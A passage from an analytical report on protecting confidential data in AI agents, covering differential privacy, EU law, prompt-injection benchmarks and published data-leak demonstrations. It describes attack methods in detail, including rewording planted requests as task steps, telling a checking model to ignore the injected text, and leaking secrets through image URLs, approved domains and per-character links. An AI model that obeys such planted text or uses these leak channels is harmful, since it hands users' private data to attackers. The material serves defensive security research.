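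### Training on the data and restricting who can ask

People who favour training answer that retrieval gives a model only a few passages at a time, and no single email shows how a company bargains. An experienced buyer has learned this over years of negotiations, and his employer controls whom he works for and what he signs rather than trying to wipe his memory. A model could learn the same habits from thousands of records, including patterns that nobody would know to search for. If only people entitled to read the records can query the model, it can reveal to them only what they could already have read.

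The US Defense Department has considered this on a much larger scale. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review cited a defence official as saying that the department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models were already answering questions about such data, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but they weren't learning from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the models. Earlier contracts for training had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that the new models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

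The official described several safeguards. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The department would still own the data, and the company's employees would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. Before using any classified material, the department would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

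These measures mainly keep the secrets from the AI companies and the public. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the information was unlikely to become public, but warned that if the whole department used one model, it could give staff classified information above their clearance. None of the four measures addresses that risk. Ownership of the data doesn't determine who can question the model. A trial with satellite images can show whether training helps, but not whether the model would reveal one unit's secrets to another.

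The department could train a separate model for each level of clearance, which would require only a few models because someone cleared for top secret material may generally also see secret material. But an analyst also needs a reason to know each secret, which is why agencies have compartments, and covering every combination of compartments would take as many models as it would adapters. A compromise would be to train one model for a small unit whose members all work on the same files. The second view is strongest in that case, because every user is allowed to read everything the weights contain.

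Later news has been about using models on classified networks, which doesn't require training them on the data there. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data and for the next level up. The department was also replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, as saying that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies' models. He wants several suppliers from now on because the leading model changes every month or even every week.

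Frequent changes of model are a reason to prefer retrieval to training. With retrieval, the department can connect each new model to the same library of classified reports. If it had trained Claude on those reports, it would also have to train each replacement, then destroy the old weights or guard them indefinitely.

The department also has simpler ways to make its models more useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's own platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's impression of an unclassified service, but training on confidential data wouldn't add either feature.

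### Limiting what one record can change

A company that wants untrusted people to query a model trained on its records can't rely on restricted access. It can instead train the model so that no single record has much effect on it. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this idea exact. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

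Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr stands for probability, which the definition uses because training involves random choices. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become when one record is added or removed. If ε were zero, no record could affect the result, so the model would learn nothing from the data. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small exception to that limit. Developers set δ far below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one random record in full could meet the definition.

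Suppose a sales manager at Alder thinks there is a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the training data contains a certain email to Birch. If the company trained with an ε of 2, and we ignore δ, what he learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e^2, or about 7.4. That would raise the probability to about 7 percent at most.

If he starts out better informed, the same ε allows him to become more certain. A suspicion of 50 percent could rise to 88 percent. A larger ε also weakens the guarantee quickly. At an ε of 8, a suspicion of 1 percent could rise to 97 percent. These are upper limits, and real attacks usually learn less. Unlike the protection from filters or refusal training, the limits hold whatever he does with the model, including jailbreaking it or stealing the weights, because they come from how the company trained it.

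Differential privacy protects a single record, but a secret may appear in several. If k records contain it, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^(kε), again ignoring δ. With an ε of 2, the manager's 1 percent suspicion could rise as follows.

| Records containing the secret | Most that the odds can multiply | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 80% |
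| 5 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Birch's discount probably appears in the offer, the reply, the contract and a dozen invoices, so a privacy guarantee for each document protects it very little. The company could instead treat everything about one supplier as a single record. It would then need many suppliers, because the method hides each one among the others. With only 40, the added noise would leave little for the model to learn. The company would also have to find mentions of a supplier outside its own files, such as an email in which a buyer tells Alder that Birch is cheaper.

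The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover general patterns either, such as a company's bargaining habits, even if those are secret. If the emails show that the company always accepts a price 4 percent above its first bid, a model can learn this from the other suppliers' records even if Birch's are missing. Alder would find this more useful than any past discount.

The definition also does not specify which ε a company should choose. Lahjouji and Colaco note that most organisations fix the privacy limit first and accept the accuracy that remains. The alternative is to decide how accurate the answers must be and then give up as little privacy as possible. The purchasing company might prefer to fix the accuracy first for its own buyers, but it should fix the privacy limit first for a page that suppliers can query.

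### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all language models. Abadi, Chu and colleagues described it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each round of training on the negotiation emails would go like this.

1. The software picks a random batch of emails, giving every email the same small chance of selection.
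2. It computes a separate gradient for each email. The gradient is a long list of numbers that indicates how to change the weights so that the model predicts this email better.
3. It clips every gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. If g is the gradient and ‖g‖ its length, the software uses g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C set to 1, it shrinks a gradient of length 20 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged.
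4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a setting that the developer chooses.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size, uses it to update the weights, and adds the privacy cost of the round to a running total.

Clipping and noise have to be used together. An email with an odd phrase and an unusual discount is hard for the model to predict, so it produces a long gradient and would leave a strong trace in ordinary training. After clipping, the email can change the total by at most C. The software can then add enough noise to mask a change of that size, which would be impossible if one email could change the total by any amount. The patterns that many emails share add up over the batch, so the noise affects them much less.

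Every round of training reveals a little about the data, so the software has to track the total. Adding up the worst case for each round would exceed any sensible limit long before training finished. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter calculation that accounts for the exact shape of the noise. In one example with 10,000 rounds, the best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26 at the same δ, which proves a stronger privacy guarantee for the same model.

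The privacy guarantee lowers a model's accuracy and requires more computing. Larger batches reduce the loss of accuracy, because the same noise is smaller relative to the sum of more gradients, but they need more data and more processing in each round. Google's work on scaling laws for private training (2025) found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should usually train a much smaller model with much larger batches than without privacy.

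### What VaultGemma gave up

Google used those findings to build VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it released with open weights in September 2025. Google called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words. Google's software cut longer documents into several sequences and packed shorter ones together. A ten-page contract would fill about seven sequences, and if its price appeared in three of them, the third row of the table above would apply. Google says VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Google also gave the model the openings of training passages and detected no memorised continuations.

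Training for privacy made the model less capable. Google judged it comparable to ordinary models of similar size from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored about 11 percent, against about 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size. On the harder half of ARC, a school science test, it scored 26 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices, while Gemma 3 scored 38 percent. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also learned from the outputs of a larger model. But a method that suppresses rare facts would likely cause a large loss on trivia.

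The purchasing company could take a capable model trained on public text and apply DP-SGD only while fine-tuning it on the negotiation records. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their private model reached 87.8 percent accuracy at an ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The model had already learned English, so it only had to learn the task, which thousands of examples had in common. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records, so any private details in the original web text remain as exposed as before.

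With this approach, the model behind a help page could learn the company's tone and the usual order of its paperwork. The purchasing assistant couldn't learn what Birch charges for a bracket unless that price appeared so often in the training data that the protection became too weak to hide it. The company would still need the archive for facts like this.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

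If training records contain personal data, such as the names and messages of sales staff, European companies also have to ask whether the trained model itself counts as personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, disagreed a few months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, says that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous.

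The Board's test requires two probabilities to be insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The second is that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data can't pass the test.

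The company has to prove its claim with documents. Regulators can examine how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks that try to extract training text or infer facts about people. The Board set no maximum ε for differential privacy and no acceptable success rate for attacks, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

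The opinion partly supports both views on training. A company that keeps names out of the training data can more easily argue that its model is anonymous. But the Board also distinguished models open to the public from those only a company's employees can use, since fewer people could attack the latter, and with fewer methods. Restricting access can therefore help a model count as anonymous, although it doesn't change what the weights contain. Contract prices are mostly outside the test because the law protects people, not firms, so a model could count as anonymous even if it revealed every discount the company had received.

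The meaning of "personal data" has since been disputed. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. In November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into law, so that information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change because they thought it would narrow the definition too far. The change could matter when one company trains a model's weights and another runs them, since the second company might have no way to tell whose emails they were trained on.

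## Whether models resist a determined attacker

The third position depends on models ignoring planted instructions almost every time, even when an attacker keeps trying. Developers measure this by attacking their own agents, and in 2026 some of the attack success rates they published fell to zero or close to it. A company that wants to rely on such a figure needs to know who wrote the attacks and whether the writers could adapt them to the agent.

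### How a test works

A tester starts with a scenario made up of an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could plant text, and a harmful action. For the purchasing assistant, the task might be to compare this week's offers. The planted text would be a paragraph in Alder's offer, and the harmful action would be a web request containing Birch's price. The tester runs the agent, and a program checks the agent's tool calls for the harmful action. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent took that action.

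Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection with several AI developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, but they controlled only one piece of text. They usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

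Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For a company facing a persistent attacker, that count is more useful than the success rate because it measures how often someone eventually succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less about the agent's tools and conversation. This is reasonable for a stranger who plants malicious instructions on a web page, but less so for a supplier, who can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise attacks on it.

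### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest test to run reuses a fixed collection of attacks. This makes models easy to compare, but the attacks are often out of date, as AgentDojo's are, and a developer may have trained the model being tested on similar texts. An adaptive attacker tries texts on the system they want to break and revises the ones that came closest to working. A language model can do this automatically, and OpenAI trained one to attack Atlas.

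*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the defences only changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these two, but an automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected commands, the fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and the search 96 percent. The search also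 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of four filters, and 71 percent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

One attack on Prompt Sandwiching described the harmful action as a credential check that the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the planted step looks like part of the job. Alder could use the same trick by writing that its discount applies only after the assistant registers the buyer's current bracket price.

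Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the text. If both runs make the same tool call, planted text probably caused it. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about MELON. With that information, it added a note telling any system only summarising the text to ignore the planted instructions, and succeeded 95 percent of the time.

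The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer whose automated attacker finds nothing therefore can't assume that a person would also fail.

These attackers worked under favourable conditions, including plenty of computing power. In attacks on filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a supplier would rarely get. The models were also older than today's. All twelve defences try to stop a model from being fooled or to detect an attack, so the results aren't evidence against systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which limit what a fooled model can do.

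### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a situation close to the purchasing assistant's, in which an agent holds a secret while it reads a stranger's text. They gave the agent a fake access token, told it to send the token only to one trusted address, and then asked it to summarise a web page. Each trial used a clean page and a poisoned one, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token with the poisoned page but not with the clean one. The tools recorded what the agent tried to send without sending it.

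Ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct commands and instructions hidden in a page's code, all failed to make OpenAI's GPT-4o leak a confidential token in 200 trials. The researchers then reworded the request. One page asked the agent to add an "integrity signature" containing the token, and another presented the token as a configuration value. Each succeeded in all 20 trials. Five of the six models tested leaked far more often when the researchers reworded the request.

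Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of the signature request succeeded between 0 and 100 percent of the time, with an average of 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96 percent chance that at least one worked. But thirteen new requests with other pretexts failed in all 130 trials. The hard part was finding a page that worked, because the researchers could then replace the signature with another kind of field and still succeed up to 60 percent of the time.

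Removing the confidentiality rule from GPT-4o's instructions made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded 31.9 percent of the time with the rule and 38.1 percent without it, a gap within the variation between runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the attacks worked because the model treated the planted step as part of its task, not because they persuaded it to break a rule.

They then compared defences against the reworded attacks.

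| Model | Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary confidentiality rule | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | Rule that lists forbidden uses and adds "in any form" | 0% |
| GPT-4o | The same list without "in any form" | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate input channel for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign's preference training | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One model plans; another reads the page without the token | 0% |
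| Llama 3.1 8B | Data may go only to approved addresses | 0% |

Llama's first three rows are too close to rank. SecAlign stopped a plain "ignore previous instructions" attack in all 20 trials, while the same attack worked every time on the undefended model. So the training worked on the kind of attack it was meant for, but didn't carry over to an agent with a tool and a secret.

The last two defences held by design. The model that read the page never had the token, and the software refused requests to any other address. Splitting the agent in two preserved nine of ten useful summaries, though this task was easy to split. A filter that searched outgoing data for the token was less reliable. Even after the researchers extended it to decode several encodings, it missed every leak in which the page asked for the token in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code.

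GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models are small, so the rates would probably be lower for a current model. In the ChatGPT product, four attacks of this type failed in all 48 trials. Rahman and Kim couldn't tell whether a different model, a filter or something else had stopped them. The experiment still shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can mislead, because GPT-4o's perfect score on the openly worded attacks didn't predict how it would respond to the others.

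### No success in 720 attempts

The best published result for a complete product comes from a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack could have led to theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or other irreversible harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a second model checks the agent's actions.

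OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same scenarios in Codex. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83 percent) in Auto-review mode and 137 of 720 (19.03 percent) in Full Access mode.

Anthropic's models did much better in this comparison, but it covers particular versions under particular conditions. OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser tool for both products, so the comparison did not test the protections in either company's own browser extension. Sol also ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models did not, though this should have hurt Sol little, if at all.

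Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't adapt them to any of the models in the comparison. OpenAI's worse result is more striking because its model failed more than a hundred times on attacks tuned against a competitor's model. Nobody in this test studied auto mode and looked for a way past it.

The zero result is mostly due to the models' training. With the additional safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had an average success rate of 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop, so the test can't show how well it handles an attack that has already fooled Claude.

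In a pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find actions that auto mode's classifier would wrongly allow. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Apollo chose the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the 7 percent isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

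### What zero successes can rule out

An agent that withstands 720 attempts may still have a weakness that the next attempt would find. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^720. This chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42 percent.

Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound, because any higher success rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95 percent of such tests. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same bound.

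But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If a planted text fails once against a model, it will often fail the next nine times for the same reason. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1 percent.

The right figure probably lies between the two, because models don't respond identically every time. Testing three Claude models also provides less than three times as much evidence as testing one would, because they faced the same scenarios and had similar training.

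Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. They don't cover methods that nobody at Trajectory Labs thought of, or prompts that the user pastes in. An Anthropic researcher used a pasted prompt to get Claude to send out an employee's keys in 24 of 25 runs.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his attacks on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of runs, in samples of only five. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and replied that auto mode is a convenience feature whose best-effort classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attack made up of harmless-looking steps. Anthropic considers operating-system isolation, together with limits on network access, to be the real security boundary.

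Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* notes that it had no independent confirmation of Rehberger's rate. Four successes in five runs are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent, but even 28 percent is far above either bound from the 720 attempts. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The two results can therefore both be correct, but a company whose data is stolen is harmed either way.

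### Rates for the newest models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks were selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5, 0.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but the competitors' public versions may have had some.

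These attacks did not adapt to the model, so Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the new one. It succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8. The successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, which scan tool results for planted instructions, 0.18 percent of attempts succeeded, across 4 scenarios.

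Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't optimise against the exact system they want to break, and that repeated attempts may expose them. But Shade had learned its attacks on older models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

For agents that use a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the same system card as showing that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 percent, which is a good result but weaker than the headline suggests.

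OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement, with the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rising from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* attributes the 96.23 percent figure to GPT-5.6 Sol and stresses that such rates aren't the probability of a real breach.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, the attacking model that OpenAI also uses in training. In its account of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks after training on them. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that Astra would resist attackers who use different methods. The result also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.2 percent, because the companies used different attacks and scenarios.

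Resistance to attack has improved substantially across model generations, but a company can't assume that any capable new model is resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack. Attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had nearly the same science score. How the maker trained a model seemed to matter more than the model's general ability.

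### How small rates grow with repetition

If an attack succeeds with probability p and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even a 0.1 percent success rate gives an attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. At 0.01 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent. At 0.42 percent, the more favourable bound from the Trajectory Labs test, it would be above 98 percent.

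In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The table compares measured success rates on Gray Swan's benchmarks with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an older benchmark. The others come from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
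|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repeated attempts helped the attackers less than the formula predicts because some scenarios were much easier than others. Further attempts at an easy scenario add nothing once one has succeeded, and attempts at a very hard one may never succeed. Shade's successes were also concentrated in some scenarios. If every attempt on Opus 5 had had the same 0.56 percent chance, Shade would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13. For a company that doesn't know whether its own agent is an easy target, the risk from repeated attacks is therefore lower than the formula predicts, but if the agent is an easy target, the average rate greatly understates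 the risk.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and for several models it grew faster after participants had probably found an effective strategy. Participants used one template to tell the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model.

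The formula also poorly describes a supplier with one particular target. If Alder sent the company 1,000 hostile offers, somebody would notice. Alder is more likely to practise privately on a copy of the assistant until it finds a text that works, then send that text once. Its chance of success then depends on how often that text works and how closely the copy resembles the real assistant, and hardly at all on the average success rate of its drafts.

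An attacker who doesn't care which company he steals data from can put his text on a public web page. If 1,000 agents with access to private data read it and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being fooled, he can expect one success. Agents that use the same model in similar ways may also be fooled by the same texts, so he could get nothing from most texts and then data from many companies at once.

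### Evidence that would change minds

Critics of trained resistance have asked for independent tests, and Willison says he would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code. A convincing test of Claude Code would need skilled people attacking the current product directly, with full knowledge of its defences and a good reason to succeed. To bring the upper bound on the attack success rate below 0.1 percent, the test would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful attacks, rather than many more runs of the same 72.

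Such tests have started. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times this year. It also runs a three-week public bug bounty, with large prizes, for prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them. If experienced attackers found almost nothing there, or only attacks that couldn't be reused, the case for trusting models with moderately sensitive data would be much stronger.

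Even that might not persuade David C, who objects that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. He would probably need a mechanism that enforces one, and evidence that it holds against attackers who know how it works. Willison also predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, though he hopes to be proved wrong. A year without one would be only weak evidence against his prediction, because when data is stolen, the user may get a normal answer and never learn of the theft.

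People who favour trained resistance already accept that some attacks will succeed, so a single demonstration shouldn't change their minds. They should reconsider if independent researchers repeatedly got the newest models to follow planted instructions about as often as Rehberger did, or if a low-effort attack template worked across many products and kept working after developers retrained their models. Data thefts from companies that had used auto mode as intended would be stronger evidence, particularly if a fixed list of approved addresses would have prevented them.

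## Whether every way out can be closed

Keeping private data apart from outward channels and having outside code check each action both depend on knowing every outward channel an agent has. Code can't block a channel that nobody has noticed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got private data out of several widely used products, most of which already had defences against this kind of theft. The table lists seven of these leaks, all of them demonstrations. None of the reports names a victim.

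| Leak | Private data | Untrusted content | Overlooked channel | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Work email and files | An email | An image fetched through an approved Microsoft Teams address | A change on Microsoft's servers |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Customer records | A public contact form | An image from an approved domain that had expired | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted where agents can send output |
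| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT, 2025 | A Gmail inbox | An email | A web request from OpenAI's servers | ChatGPT may no longer alter a web address |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT, disclosed January 2026 | Gmail and other connected services | An email or shared file | The choice among prepared links | Fixed in December 2025; OpenAI now checks links against an index of public pages |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Files in the user's folder | A document | An upload to an approved Anthropic address | The network proxy accepts only the session's own token |
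| Claude's web-fetch tool, July 2026 | Memories of earlier chats | A web page | The choice among links on that page | Claude may no longer follow links it finds on fetched pages |
| ChatGPT's code containers, September 2026 | A Gmail inbox | A prompt or shared conversation | Notes attached to software packages in an internal store | OpenAI closed the route through the store |

### Approved addresses that led to the attacker

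Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a worker's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal from both by sending the worker one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three defences. A classifier looked for planted instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as a request to the human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The software that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved sites, so the researchers had Copilot request an image through a Microsoft Teams service, which was approved and would fetch any address passed to it. They used an address that they controlled and that contained the stolen data.

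The worker only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, and didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Willison explains that the researchers filled the email with sections on likely topics, such as leave and new staff, so that Copilot would retrieve it. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

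Microsoft already knew that attackers could use images to leak data. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the same problem in Bing Chat, where Microsoft blocked outside images in May 2023. After EchoLeak, the problem came back in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain outside images. In an attack Willison described in May 2026, opening an email could send the attacker working download links to the user's files.

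The ForcedLeak attack also used an image to send data out. Salesforce's Agentforce answers questions about a company's customers, including people who have filled in the company's public contact form. Noma Security's researchers hid instructions in a form, and when an employee asked about that entry, the agent put other customers' email addresses into an image's URL. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. According to Willison, the researchers registered it and received the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

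SecurityWeek reported that Salesforce got the domain back and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September 2025, more than two weeks before the flaw became public. The approved list may well have been correct when someone wrote it, but it became dangerous because nobody checked whether Salesforce still owned every domain on it.

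Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network proxy let that traffic through. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, shows how an attacker could use this to steal files. In the demonstration, a user gave Claude a folder of property files and a document containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers. Most of the demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also worked on the larger Opus 4.5.

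PromptArmor says Rehberger had found the weakness in Claude's chat service before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic later changed the proxy to reject any request without the token issued to that session. It concluded that approving an address gives an agent every function available there, including ones the developer hadn't considered. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it approved a file-sharing site so that its assistant could download suppliers' drawings, because the assistant could then also upload contracts to an account that Alder controls.

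Some lists of approved sites fail for simpler reasons. Google's coding product Antigravity restricted its browser to sites on such a list, but Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page and read the requests sent to it.

### Links that spell out a secret

ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's deep research feature. A user who had connected it to Gmail received an email whose hidden instructions told the agent to find personal details in the inbox and open a web address that included them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses that the request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's employer could not block or record it. The researchers told The Record that the same method would work with other connected services, such as Google Drive and SharePoint, and could expose contracts and customer records.

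OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. It could open a link exactly as written, but it couldn't add a name or a price to the end. Radware reported a way around this rule on 26 September. Its *ZombieAgent* paper describes a new email containing 37 complete links, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the secret and spelled it out by opening the matching links in order, which the attacker's server recorded.

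Requests can arrive out of order, and software may not fetch the same page twice, which would garble any name with a repeated letter. The researchers solved both problems by using a separate set of links for each position in the text. A 20-character name then needs 740 links, which still fit easily into an email.

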